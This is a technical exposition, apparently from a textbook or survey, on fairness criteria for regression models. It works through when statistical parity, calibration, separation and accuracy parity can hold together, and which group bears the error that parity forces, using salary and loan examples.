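Smola and Smola prove that whenever the groups' data differ, even if their base rates are equal, a model that passes every criterion on a finite list violates some criterion that is not on the list. This matters for predictions that can take any value. An auditor who finds equal selection rates at ten salary cut-offs has not established statistical parity, because the two groups' distributions of predicted salaries can agree at those ten points and differ between them.

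### Statistical parity and calibration within groups

This conflict carries over to continuous targets. The argument that the best predictions fail statistical parity when average salaries differ applies to every model that is calibrated within groups, and it takes two lines:

1. Under calibration within groups, each group's average prediction equals its average target.
2. Under statistical parity, the groups' average predictions are equal, so their average targets must be equal too.

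The proof uses only averages, so it applies to the weak form of statistical parity as well.

If the averages are equal, the two criteria can hold together even though the groups' targets differ in other ways. In Case 2, where salaries in B are noisier, raising every salary in B by 10 gives the best predictions the same distribution in both groups. These predictions are calibrated within each group, but sufficiency fails because, among people with a prediction of 60, actual salaries vary more in B than in A. Calibration within groups implies sufficiency for a yes/no target, where the average determines the whole distribution, but not for a salary.

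Sufficiency conflicts with statistical parity in more situations than calibration does. Sufficiency means that people with the same prediction have the same distribution of salaries in both groups. If the predictions also have the same distribution in both groups, as statistical parity requires, then the salaries must too. Sufficiency and statistical parity therefore cannot both hold when the groups' salaries differ, even if they differ only in spread.

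### Separation and calibration within groups

This pair can hold together when the target is continuous. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the target Y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. We can think of Y as an exam mark, where anything above 0.5 is a pass. The model's only input is whether the person passed. Its best prediction is 0.75 for those who passed and 0.25 for those who failed. Group A makes up 90% of those who passed and 10% of those who failed, and group membership has no other connection with the mark. The average mark is 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B.

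- **Calibration within groups** holds. In both groups, the marks of people who passed are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and average 0.75, and those of people who failed average 0.25. Sufficiency holds as well, since the whole distribution is the same, not only the average.
- **Separation** holds because the mark determines the prediction. Everyone with a mark of 0.6 gets 0.75, whichever group they belong to.
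- **Accuracy parity** also holds. Among people with the same prediction, the errors are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25, so the MSE is 0.5²/12 = 1/48 in both groups. The average absolute error is 1/8 in both.
- **Statistical parity** fails, because 90% of A and only 10% of B receive the higher prediction.

So the model is imperfect and the base rates differ, yet separation, sufficiency and accuracy parity all hold.

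This is possible because of how the two criteria constrain A's share of the people with a given target and prediction. Under separation this share depends only on the target, and under sufficiency only on the prediction. If two targets can occur with the same prediction, A's share must therefore be the same at both. With a yes/no target, any imperfect score has some value that occurs among both positives and negatives, so A's share must be the same in both classes, which means equal base rates. In the exam example, marks of 0.3 and 0.8 never occur with the same prediction, so A's share can be 10% below the pass mark and 90% above it. This can also happen when the target is not continuous. With marks of 1, 2 and 3, a model that always identifies a 1 but cannot distinguish a 2 from a 3 can satisfy both criteria.

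The general theorem allows for this exception. Mitchell and colleagues state that separation and sufficiency together imply either that the groups do not differ or that some combination of group, score and target never occurs. In most regression problems every combination can occur. With normal noise, as in our salary example, any salary is possible for any prediction, so separation and sufficiency conflict as they do for a yes/no target.

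The exam example is also unusual because the model's input is a consequence of the target. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, point out that separation is natural for such inputs, but that predictions are usually about the future, so the inputs come before the target. For example, a CV is written before the salary it is used to predict.

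### When the conflict returns

Calibration within groups is weaker than sufficiency, so excluding separation with sufficiency does not automatically exclude separation with calibration. For this pair, Elzayn and Goldin extend their equation to any target. Let R be the prediction, m(y) the average prediction among people whose target is y, and π(y) group A's share of those people. Write G = 1 for members of A and G = 0 for members of B. For a model that is calibrated over the whole population, splitting the covariance of target and group by prediction gives

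Cov(Y, G) = D_cal + Cov(R, G).

Splitting the covariance of prediction and group by target gives

Cov(R, G) = D_sep + Cov(m(Y), π(Y)).

Since Cov(Y, G) also equals Cov(Y, π(Y)), it follows that

D_sep + D_cal = Cov(Y − m(Y), π(Y)).

The right-hand side is zero if A's share has no linear relationship with the average shortfall of the predictions. In the exam example, the shortfall is y − 0.25 below the pass mark and y − 0.75 above it. It averages zero in each half, and A's share is constant there, so the covariance is zero although the MSE is not. Accuracy and the total violation are therefore less closely linked than they are for a yes/no target. A change that only makes predictions less scattered among people with the same target lowers the MSE but does not change the total violation.

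Elzayn and Goldin then prove that the impossibility returns under two conditions:

- A's share of the people at each target level only rises, or only falls, as the target rises.
- The average prediction m(y) never changes by more than the target does.

Under the second condition, the shortfall y − m(y) never falls as the target rises. If A's share also moves in only one direction, the covariance is zero only if one of the two is constant. A constant share means the groups have the same target distribution, and a constant shortfall means the model predicts perfectly. The exam example breaks the second condition because the average prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the pass mark.

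Case 1, where the noise variance is 36 in both groups, meets both conditions. A's share rises steadily with salary, and the average best prediction rises by 0.74 to 0.78 for each unit increase in salary. The best model is calibrated within groups, so it must violate separation. Among people who earn 55, the best predictions average 56.3 in A and 53.7 in B, and the gap is about 2.6 at every salary. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for this violation. In Case 2, A's share starts to fall above a salary of about 109 because salaries in B are more spread out, but separation still fails. At a salary of 55, the best predictions average 56.3 in A and 53.0 in B.

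### Whether a regression model can satisfy separation at all

The gap of 2.6 arises because a recorded salary contains noise. A person in B who earns 55 is above the group's average of 50 partly through good luck, so the best prediction for them tends to lie below 55, closer to 50. For a person in A who earns 55, it tends to lie above 55, closer to 60. Baer and colleagues conclude that separation is a poor criterion, since even the best prediction violates it whenever the target contains noise. They propose comparing people with the same best prediction f* instead of the same recorded target. The best prediction satisfies this criterion by construction, but nobody knows f*, so an auditor would have to use the most accurate model available.

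A model can still satisfy separation if the best predictions and the noise are both normal. The best predictions are pulled towards the group average, and Baer and colleagues undo this by stretching each group's predictions away from that average. In Case 1 the stretching factor is 1.36. In both groups, people who earn 55 then get predictions with an average of 55 and the same spread, so separation holds. The MSE rises from 36 to 49 in both groups.

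In Case 1, the firm can achieve separation with less error. Separation still holds after any change that applies the same formula to everyone's prediction, so the firm can afterwards multiply each prediction's distance from the overall average of 58 by 0.76. The MSE is then 36.3 in A and 39.9 in B, so accuracy parity, which held before, fails by 3.6. The average predictions are 59.5 in A and 52.0 in B, so the model is no longer calibrated within groups.

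Case 2 is harder because salaries in B are less predictable. After the stretching, predictions for people with the same salary have a variance of 49 in A and 105 in B. The method of Baer and colleagues equalises the variances by adding random noise with a variance of 56 to every prediction in A. Two people in A with identical CVs would get different predictions, and the model would be less accurate for A without being more accurate for B.

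These constructions depend on the normal distribution. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, consider a setting in which the group influences both the model's input and an unrecorded factor, and the target is a weighted sum of the two plus noise. They prove that if the error in the input and the error in the rest of the target are not both normal, every linear model that uses the input violates separation. The proof assumes that the input affects the target, that the target depends on the group, and that the error distributions are smooth and have no gaps. Collecting more data does not remove the violation, because the result concerns the true distributions.

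Tang and Zhang give an exact condition for any model that always makes the same prediction from the same inputs. Separation holds exactly when, at each target value, the inputs that lead to each possible prediction have the same total probability in every group. This is easy to satisfy if the inputs do not depend on the group once the target is known, as in the exam example. Otherwise, it would take a coincidence or a model built for the purpose.

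Tang and Zhang prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can satisfy separation and still be informative if its predictions are partly random. They suggest giving the model random numbers as an extra input and training it with a penalty for violating separation. As in Case 2, the drawback is that chance decides part of each person's prediction. Exact separation is therefore rarely a realistic standard for an ordinary model of salaries or prices.

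### Statistical parity and separation

With a yes/no target, only a useless score satisfies both criteria, but with three target values a useful score can satisfy them too. Suppose salaries are 40, 60 or 100, the two groups are the same size, and the model's only input is whether a person holds a certificate. At each salary, the certificate is equally common in both groups.

| Salary | Proportion with the certificate | Share of A at this salary | Share of B at this salary |
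|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 60 | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 40% | 20% |

Half of each group holds the certificate (8% + 10% + 32% across the three salary levels in A, and 4% + 30% + 16% in B). The best group-blind model predicts about 77 for people with the certificate and 55 for people without it, so both groups have the same distribution of predictions, and statistical parity holds. Separation also holds, because at any given salary the certificate does not depend on the group. Both criteria hold even though the predictions are informative and the groups' average salaries differ (68 in A, 64 in B).

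This works because A has more people at both ends of the scale. The extra high earners raise A's proportion of certificates, the extra low earners reduce it, and the two effects cancel. This cancellation cannot happen with only two salaries. The model still fails the other criteria. It is not calibrated within groups, because certificate holders earn 82 on average in A and 71 in B, and its MSE is 546 in A and 349 in B.

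The cancellation cannot happen if A's target is at least as high as B's at every rank and higher at some ranks, and the average prediction m(y) rises with y. Under separation, m(y) is the same function in both groups. If we pair the members of A and B by rank, the person from A therefore never has a lower average prediction than their counterpart and sometimes has a higher one. The average prediction is then higher in A, so even the weak form of statistical parity fails. In Case 1, for example, salaries in A are 10 higher at every rank. The first model that satisfied separation there had average predictions of 60 in A and 50 in B, and the second had 59.5 and 52.0.

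### Why accuracy parity behaves differently

For a model that is calibrated within groups, each group's MSE has a simple formula:

MSE = variance of the target − variance of the predictions.

If predictions are calibrated, the variance of the target equals the MSE plus the variance of the predictions. Elzayn and Goldin prove this for a yes/no target, but the argument works for any target. The variance of the target is the average variance among people with the same prediction plus the variance of the average target across predictions. Under calibration, the average target among people with the same prediction equals that prediction, so the first part is the MSE and the second is the variance of the predictions.

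A yes/no target with base rate p has variance p(1 − p), so base rates of 50% and 10% give variances of 0.25 and 0.09. For both groups to have an MSE of 0.06, the predictions would need a variance of 0.19 in the first group and 0.03 in the second. The model would then have to explain 76% of the variance in the first group and 33% in the second, which can happen only by coincidence or design. Base rates equally far from 50%, such as 30% and 70%, are an exception because they give the same variance.

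The mean of a continuous target can differ between groups while its variance and noise stay the same, so the best model in Case 1 has accuracy parity even though average salaries differ. Statistical parity, however, forces errors when base rates differ, as Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon proved for classifiers, and a model can combine it with accuracy parity only by being less accurate.

Separation does not guarantee accuracy parity either. It makes errors equally large for people with the same target, but a group's MSE also depends on the share of its members with each target. If errors are larger for some targets than for others, the group with a larger share of its members at those targets has the larger MSE. In the certificate example, errors are largest for people who earn 100, and A has twice as many of them, so A has the larger MSE.

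The table assumes that the groups' targets differ.

| Pair of criteria | Yes/no target | Continuous target |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity and calibration within groups | Impossible | Impossible if the means differ; possible if only the spread or shape differs |
| Statistical parity and sufficiency | Impossible | Impossible |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only with a perfect score | Possible if the targets fall into ranges that the model never confuses; impossible if every target can occur with every prediction |
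| Separation and calibration within groups | Only with a perfect score | Possible, as in the exam example; impossible for an imperfect model if one group's share only rises or only falls with the target and the average prediction never changes by more than the target does |
| Statistical parity and separation | Only with a useless score | Possible with three or more target values; impossible if one group's targets are higher at every rank and the average prediction rises with the target |
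| Accuracy parity and calibration within groups | Possible if the variances of the predictions differ by exactly as much as those of the targets | Possible; the best group-aware model satisfies both if the noise is equal |
| Accuracy parity and separation | Possible if errors are equally large for positives and negatives | Possible, for example if errors are equally large at every target |

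## The error that statistical parity forces, and which group bears it

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and 60% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B would repay. A perfectly accurate model would approve 60% of A and 20% of B, which would violate statistical parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under statistical parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Here the difference is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.2 or more.

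The proof compares the share of people the bank approves with the share who would repay. If the bank approves a share q of A, it makes mistakes on at least |0.6 − q| of A, because each mistake adds or removes only one approval. Likewise, it makes mistakes on at least |q − 0.2| of B. Parity requires q to be the same in both groups, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

If the bank can tell perfectly who would repay, every q from 0.2 to 0.6 gives a sum of 0.4, but each q divides the errors differently between the groups. The last column assumes that A makes up 80% of applicants.

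| Approval rate in both groups | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Sum | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

A bank that minimised its overall error rate would approve 60% of each group. Its only mistakes would be loans to people in B who will not repay. These loans would go to 40% of B, but the overall error rate would be only 8%. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can be small even when the minority's error is large.

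Zhao and colleagues show that if the approval rates are close but not equal, the bound falls by the difference between them. If the bank approves 50% of A and 40% of B, for example, the error rates add up to at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

### The bound for a continuous target

The regression version replaces the gap in base rates with the distance between the groups' target distributions. Zhao proves that when predictions satisfy statistical parity,

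error in A + error in B ≥ W(targets in A, targets in B).

The error is the RMSE when the distance is W, and the average absolute error when the distance is W₁. In Case 1 both distances are 10.

1. W obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from A's salaries to B's salaries by way of the two groups' predictions gives W(salaries A, salaries B) ≤ W(salaries A, predictions A) + W(predictions A, predictions B) + W(predictions B, salaries B).
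2. Under statistical parity the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so the middle term is zero.
3. The distance between A's salaries and A's predictions is at most the RMSE in A. The RMSE pairs each person's salary with that person's own prediction, while W uses whichever pairing needs the least movement. The same holds for B.

The argument uses nothing about how anyone built the model, so it covers group-aware and group-blind models alike.

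Zhao also shows that some models reach the bound exactly. Suppose a score computed from the inputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups. The target is the score minus 1 in one group and the score plus 1 in the other, with no noise. The targets are 2 apart at every rank, so W = 2. A model that predicts the score itself is wrong by 1 for everyone, so the two RMSEs add up to 2, which equals W.

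A model that predicts the score plus 0.5 also attains the bound, with errors of 1.5 in one group and 0.5 in the other. The bound constrains the sum of the errors but doesn't determine how that sum is split between the groups.

Chi and colleagues give a version for approximate parity, stated in MSE:

MSE in A + MSE in B ≥ ½ × (W₁ between targets − W₁ between predictions)²,

as long as the targets are further apart than the predictions. The factor of ½ comes from squaring. Two errors that add up to 10 have squares that add up to at least 50, which happens when both are 5. In Case 1 the right-hand side is therefore 50 under exact parity, and 12.5 if the predictions stay 5 apart.

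Noise can make all these bounds uninformative. In Case 1, the best predictions have an MSE of 36 in each group, so the sum is already 72 without any fairness constraint, and a lower bound of 50 gives a firm no information. Zhao's bound on excess risk for noisy data is the distance between the groups' best predictions minus twice the sum of the groups' smallest possible errors. In Case 1 that is 10 − 2 × (6 + 6) = −14, which imposes no constraint.

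Squared error has a sharper bound. Noise adds the same amount to a group's MSE whatever the model predicts, so the three steps also work with the best predictions in place of the salaries. The square roots of the excess MSE in A and in B therefore add up to at least the distance between the groups' best predictions, which is 10 in Cases 1 and 2. The two roots could be 5 and 5, 2 and 8, or 0 and 10.

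### The exact price for group-aware models

For a group-aware model, the smallest excess MSE under statistical parity equals the share-weighted average of the squared distances W² between the distributions of the groups' best predictions and their barycenter, the common distribution that minimizes this average. Chzhen and colleagues derived this formula in 2020, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet derived it independently in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020).

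One half of the proof repeats step 3 above. A model that satisfies parity has the same distribution of predictions in every group, and each group's excess MSE is at least the squared distance between this distribution and the distribution of that group's best predictions.

The other half shows that a group-aware model can reach this minimum. The firm picks any common distribution and gives each person the value at their own rank. For example, someone at the 30th percentile of best predictions in B gets the 30th percentile of the common distribution. Both groups then have the same distribution of predictions, and matching by rank changes the predictions as little as possible for that common distribution. This requires that no large set of people share one best prediction, because the model would have to split them at random.

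What remains is to choose the common distribution, and the firm can do this separately at each rank. The value that minimises the share-weighted sum of squared movements is the share-weighted average, so the barycenter's value at percentile u is

0.8 × Q_A(u) + 0.2 × Q_B(u).

In Case 1 the median of the best predictions is 60 in A and 50 in B, so the common median is 58. The 90th percentiles, 72.8 and 62.8, both become 70.8. Every prediction falls by 2 in A and rises by 8 in B, and the order of people within each group stays the same.

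In general, let p be A's share of the population. At each rank A moves by 1 − p of the gap and B moves by p of it. Squaring these movements and averaging over the ranks gives the excess MSE:

- in A, (1 − p)² × W²
- in B, p² × W²
- overall, p(1 − p)² × W² + (1 − p)p² × W² = p(1 − p) × W².

With p = 0.8 and W² = 100, these are 4, 64 and 16. The table shows them added to the noise in the two cases.

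| | MSE in A | MSE in B | Overall MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, best predictions | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Case 1, best under parity | 40 | 100 | 52 |
| Case 2, best predictions | 36 | 64 | 41.6 |
| Case 2, best under parity | 40 | 128 | 57.6 |

The roots of the excess MSEs are 2 and 8, which add up to 10, so this model meets the sharper bound exactly.

The weak form of parity, which only requires equal average predictions, adds less error than the strong form when the groups also differ in spread or shape. The firm only has to shift each group's predictions by a constant, which raises the overall mean squared error by p(1 − p) times the squared difference in means. The strong form also adds p(1 − p) times the rest of W². In the earlier example, best predictions average 58 in both groups but have a standard deviation of 10 in A and 5 in B, so the weak form adds no error. The strong form adds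 0.16 × 25 = 4 overall, with 1 in A and 16 in B. It gives both groups a standard deviation of 9, so someone in B whose best prediction was 63 now gets 67, and someone whose best prediction was 53 gets 49. The average signed error is still zero in both groups.

Chzhen and colleagues tested their method on five datasets, one of which allows a rough check of the formula. It contains 1,994 US communities, and the target is the violent crime rate, scaled from 0 to 1. They split the communities by the proportion of Black residents into 970 with an average rate of 0.35 and 1,024 with an average of 0.13. With two nearly equal groups, p(1 − p) is about 0.25, and W² is at least 0.22², so parity should raise the overall MSE by at least 0.012. With random forests, the most accurate of their three base models, the MSE rose from 0.020 to 0.033, while the KS distance between the groups' predictions fell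 from 0.45 to 0.08. With the two less accurate base models, the MSE rose by 0.010 and 0.008. These figures vary by 0.002 to 0.004 between random splits of the data, so the increases are roughly what the formula predicts. The published results don't give the error for each group separately.

### Partial parity is much cheaper

A firm may decide to reduce the gap between the groups' predictions without closing it. For two groups and squared error, Wang and colleagues show that the best way to reduce W to a tolerance ε is to shrink the gap at every rank by the same factor and keep the share-weighted average at each rank unchanged. The formulas for the added error then hold with (W − ε)² in place of W².

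In Case 1, halving the gap from 10 to 5 raises the overall MSE by 0.16 × 25 = 4, a quarter of the increase under exact parity. The MSE becomes 37 in A, 52 in B and 40 overall. Closing the rest of the gap raises the overall MSE by another 12, three times as much as closing the first half. At every tolerance, the excess MSE in B is 16 times that in A.

### Why the smaller group bears most of it

Subtracting the two groups' MSEs gives the error gap under parity:

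MSE in B − MSE in A = p²W² − (1 − p)²W² + (noise in B − noise in A).

Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, the difference of their squares is p − (1 − p), so the gap is

(share of A − share of B) × W² + (noise in B − noise in A).

In Case 1 the error gap is 0.6 × 100 + 0 = 60. Parity created all of it, since the best predictions had no gap. In Case 2 the gap is 60 + 28 = 88, because the smaller group was also harder to predict. The two terms can cancel if the larger group has noisier targets. With a noise variance of 96 in A and 36 in B, both groups would have an MSE of 100.

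The size of the groups matters more as they become less equal. The table shows the excess MSE under parity when W² = 100.

| Share of A | Excess MSE in A | Excess MSE in B | Overall excess MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 0.99 |

As B gets smaller, the MSE that parity adds for its members approaches W², while the MSE it adds for the whole population approaches zero. B bears a fraction of the total excess error equal to A's share of the population, so in the 80/20 case, 20% of the people bear 80% of the excess error. The Law School dataset, a common benchmark for predicting students' grades, is about 84.6% white according to Generali Lince and colleagues. If a group-aware model satisfied parity on this dataset with the lowest possible overall error, the excess MSE would be about 30 times as large for non-white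 students as for white students.

Minimising overall error has this effect because moving A's predictions affects four times as many people as moving B's by the same amount, so the compromise with the least error is close to A's own distribution. Squared error softens the effect because it penalises one large movement more than several small ones. With absolute error and no noise, there would be no compromise. Moving A by a and B by 10 − a would give an average error of 0.8a + 0.2(10 − a), which is smallest at a = 0, so B would have to move the whole way, as in the loan example.

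With three or more groups, how much error each group bears depends on where its predictions lie relative to the other groups' as well as on its size. Le Gouic and colleagues prove the formula for the minimum excess MSE under statistical parity for any number of groups. In that formula, each group's excess MSE is its squared distance from the barycenter. Suppose three groups have average best predictions of 70, 50 and 60, the same spread, and shares of 45%, 45% and 10%. The barycenter has a mean of 60, so the smallest group's predictions do not change, and each of the two large groups has an excess MSE of 100.

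The group that bears the larger error can gain from it. In Case 1 the signed error becomes −2 in A and +8 in B, so the model under-predicts A's recorded salaries and over-predicts B's. If the firm pays people what the model predicts, each person in B gains 8 and each person in A loses 2. Chzhen and colleagues work out what this costs an employer. For one person from each group at the same rank, with best predictions of 60 and 50, the firm would have paid 110 in total and now pays 2 × 58 = 116. Total pay across the whole workforce stays the same, because 80% of people lose 2 and 20% gain 8. If the firm uses the same predictions to set insurance premiums or loan sizes, the over-prediction may harm people in B. For example, an applicant could get a loan that their actual salary cannot support.

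### What overall error hides, and what equal weights change

In Case 1, a firm that tracked only overall accuracy would see the MSE rise by 44%, from 36 to 52, but would miss that it rises by 11% in A and by 178% in B. If B made up 1% of the population, the overall MSE would rise from 36 to about 37. The firm might take this as proof that parity barely affects accuracy, even though the MSE in B would rise from 36 to 134.

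Zhao derives a lower bound on overall error that has the same weakness. The bound is the smaller group's share times the distance between the groups' targets. It equals 0.2 × 10 = 2 in Case 1 and approaches zero as the smaller group's share does. Zhao therefore recommends judging models by the balanced error rate, the unweighted average of the two groups' errors.

If the firm minimises the plain average of the two MSEs, the common mean in Case 1 is midway between the group means, at 55 instead of 58, and the excess MSE is 25 in each group.

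| | MSE in A | MSE in B | Overall MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, weights by group size | 40 | 100 | 52 |
| Case 1, equal weights | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Case 2, weights by group size | 40 | 128 | 57.6 |
| Case 2, equal weights | 61 | 89 | 66.6 |

Equal weights remove the part of the error gap that comes from group size and leave the part that comes from noise. In Case 2 the gap falls from 88 to 28, the same gap as under the best predictions. The overall MSE rises by 9 in both cases, because predictions for group A, which contains four-fifths of the people, now move by 5 instead of 2. A firm can also choose a different meeting point to make the errors equal.

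Zhao's balanced error rate for squared loss averages the groups' RMSEs, not their MSEs. Without noise, the two RMSEs add up to W at every meeting point between the groups, so the average is the same whether the groups share the error or one group bears all of it. With the same amount of noise in both groups, the average is smallest at the halfway point.

In an experiment on the Law School data, Zhao trained a neural network on the balanced error rate, with and without a penalty on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two groups. The strongest penalty reduced the KS distance between the groups' predictions from 0.30 to 0.05 and the error gap from 0.011 to 0.006. The sum of the two groups' errors was 0.069 in both cases. Moving closer to parity therefore did not widen the error gap here. No run changed only the weighting, so the effect of weighting the groups equally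 is unknown.

### Group-blind models start from a worse place

A group-blind model can have the same errors as the best group-aware model under parity, even without a parity constraint. Suppose that in Case 1 the two groups have the same distribution of CVs, and people in B earn 10 less on average than people in A with the same CV. The CVs then carry no information about the group, so the best group-blind prediction for a CV is 2 below its average salary in A and 8 above its average salary in B. The best group-aware model under parity makes the same predictions, so the MSEs are again 40 in A, 100 in B and 52 overall. The error gap of 60 comes from making one prediction for two groups of different sizes.

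This match holds only if the CVs rank in the same order in both groups. If people with some CVs earn a lot in A but little in B, the group-blind model still satisfies parity, but it averages over these differences and has a larger overall error than the best group-aware model that satisfies parity.

Zhao defines the price of parity as the loss of accuracy relative to the best unconstrained model with the same inputs. In Case 1, this price is 52 − 36 = 16 for the group-aware model and 52 − 52 = 0 for the group-blind model. Zhao claims more generally that, without noise, the price is lower for group-blind models because they are less accurate before parity is imposed. The difference in price is little guide to which model is better for anyone, since both end with the same errors. A firm that reports no loss of accuracy from parity may have started with a group-blind model that was already inaccurate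 for the minority.

The claim is not true in general. Zhao reasons that group-aware and group-blind models choose from the same set under the parity constraint, and the proof compares the exact error that parity forces on group-aware models with a lower bound on that error for group-blind ones. A small lower bound does not show that the error itself is small.

For a counterexample, suppose the only input is whether a person has a professional licence. The two groups are the same size, and in both, everyone with a licence earns 60 and everyone without one earns 50. A licence is held by 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Both kinds of model predict earnings perfectly from the licence, so both start with an MSE of zero.

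- **Group-blind under parity.** Any difference between the predictions for people with and without a licence would give the groups different distributions. The model must treat everyone alike, and its best prediction is 55 for everyone. The MSE is 25.
- **Group-aware under parity.** The groups' salaries differ only between the 40th and 60th percentiles, where A has 60 and B has 50. The model gives 55 to a randomly chosen third of A's licence holders and a third of B's non-holders, and leaves everyone else alone. The MSE is 0.2 × 25 = 5.

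Here the group-blind model pays five times as much. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, explain why the two kinds of model differ. The best group-blind model under parity depends on two numbers for each set of inputs x. One is the best group-blind prediction, and the other measures how strongly x points to one group:

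d(x) = (probability of A given x) / (share of A) − (probability of B given x) / (share of B).

The model matches inputs that are more common in A with inputs that are more common in B and moves each pair to a common prediction. According to Generali Lince and colleagues, matching a pair with best predictions h₁ and h₂ adds an error of (h₁ − h₂)² / (|d₁| + |d₂|). If the inputs reveal the group exactly and A's share is 80%, the two values of |d| are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5. The added error is then (h₁ − h₂)² / 6.25 = 0.16 (h₁ − h₂)², where 0.16 is the factor p(1 − p) in the group-aware formula. In the licence example, d is 0.4 for people with a licence and −0.4 for people without one, so matching adds 100 / 0.8 = 125. Licence holders are 20 percentage points more common in A than in B, and only this surplus needs a match, so the total added error is 0.2 × 125 = 25.

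The weaker the link between an input and the group, the more people's predictions the model has to change to correct a given imbalance, because it cannot single out members of one group. Some of these people are in the group that parity was meant to help. In the licence example, the 40% of B who hold a licence get predictions 5 below their actual salaries and the other 60% get predictions 5 above, so the average signed error in B is only +1. Divol and Gaucher also prove that the best group-blind model under parity need not preserve the order of the best predictions within a group, and that it can use features irrelevant to the target because they help reveal the group.

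The group-aware formula for which group bears the error therefore does not carry over to group-blind models. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) constructs a group-blind rule that satisfies statistical parity and has the same error in both groups, so the smaller group does not have to bear more. The paper leaves open whether any rule in its family has the smallest possible overall error.

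## Meeting both criteria at once

One model can satisfy both statistical parity and accuracy parity even when salaries differ between the groups. Statistical parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups, but the firm can choose that distribution. The distribution that minimizes overall error gives the smaller group larger errors. A different distribution makes the two groups' errors equal, but usually increases the overall error.

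### The common distribution that equalises the errors

Take a group-aware model, and let the common distribution lie a fraction t of the way from A's best predictions to B's. A person at percentile u of either group then receives

(1 − t) × Q_A(u) + t × Q_B(u).

At every rank, A moves by t of the gap between the groups and B moves by the remaining 1 − t. The errors are therefore

- MSE in A = noise in A + t²W²
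- MSE in B = noise in B + (1 − t)²W².

Since t² − (1 − t)² = 2t − 1, the two are equal when

t = 1/2 + (noise in B − noise in A) / (2W²).

If the two groups have equal noise, their predictions meet at the midpoint. If B is harder to predict, t is larger, so A's predictions move further and B's move less. The formula gives a point between the two groups as long as their noise variances differ by no more than W².

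In Case 1, t is 0.5 and both groups have an MSE of 36 + 25 = 61. In Case 2, t is 0.5 + 28/200 = 0.64 and both groups have an MSE of about 77 (36 + 41 in A and 64 + 13 in B).

| | MSE in A | MSE in B | Overall MSE | Average signed error in A | Average signed error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, parity with least error | 40 | 100 | 52 | −2 | +8 |
| Case 1, both criteria | 61 | 61 | 61 | −5 | +5 |
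| Case 2, parity with least error | 40 | 128 | 57.6 | −2 | +8 |
| Case 2, both criteria | 77 | 77 | 77 | −6.4 | +3.6 |

The second criterion raises the overall MSE by (t − share of B)² × W², which is 0.3² × 100 = 9 in Case 1 and 0.44² × 100, about 19, in Case 2. The increase is zero only if t equals B's share of the population, as in the earlier example with a noise variance of 96 in A and 36 in B. The firm can also reach the same solution by reweighting, computing the barycenter as if B made up a fraction t of the population. In Case 2, each person in B then counts about seven times as much as a person in A.

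No model that uses the same inputs can meet both criteria with a smaller error. Under statistical parity, the square roots of the two groups' excess MSEs add up to at least W. If both groups have the same MSE, M, this condition becomes

√(M − noise in A) + √(M − noise in B) ≥ W.

The left-hand side grows with M, and the solution above makes the two sides equal, so M cannot be smaller. Zhao's simpler but weaker bound is that if the two RMSEs are equal, each is at least W/2, where W is the distance between the groups' salaries. In Case 1, W/2 is 5, while the actual RMSE is √61, about 7.8.

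To find t, the firm has to estimate the noise in each group, usually from its model's MSE on new data. With 800 people in A and 200 in B, the 95% interval for the error gap in Case 2 ran from about 15 to 41. Even if the firm knew W exactly, t could be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.7. With 80 and 20 people, t could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.85, so a firm with a sample that small cannot tell whether it should move A or B further.

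The formula stops working when the groups' noise variances differ too much. If the noise variance were 36 in A and 196 in B, t would be 1.3, which is beyond B's predictions. The firm does better by leaving B's predictions unchanged and giving A's predictions the same distribution. A's MSE is then 136, still 60 below B's, and the firm can close the rest of the gap only by deliberately making A's predictions worse, for example by swapping people's ranks.

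With three or more groups, an equal split may not exist even when the noise is equal. In the earlier example with average predictions of 70, 50 and 60, no common distribution is equally far from all three groups, so the middle group has a smaller error unless the firm deliberately worsens its predictions. In *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho (2024) study the related problem of finding a barycenter about equally far from every distribution, for uses such as averaging 3D shapes. They note that giving every distribution the same weight does not guarantee equal distances.

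### Errors of equal size in opposite directions

In Case 1, the model that meets both criteria underpredicts salaries in A by 5 on average and overpredicts them in B by 5. The two groups have the same mean squared error because squaring removes the sign. If the noise is normal, about 80% of people in A get a prediction below their actual salary, compared with 20% in B.

Moving the common distribution cannot make the two groups' average signed errors equal. Average predictions are the same for both groups and average salaries are 10 apart, so the errors are always 10 apart. The firm can only choose how to split that difference, and accuracy parity in Case 2 splits it into −6.4 and +3.6. To make the signed errors equal, the firm would have to give up even the weak form of statistical parity.

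The model also loses calibration in both groups. People with a prediction of 55 earn 60 on average in A and 50 in B. Across the whole population, the average prediction is 55 but the average salary is 58, so paying people what the model predicts would cut the firm's payroll by about 5%. The parity model with the least error left the payroll unchanged. The shortfall of 3 in the average prediction accounts for the whole rise in MSE from 52 to 61, because 3² = 9.

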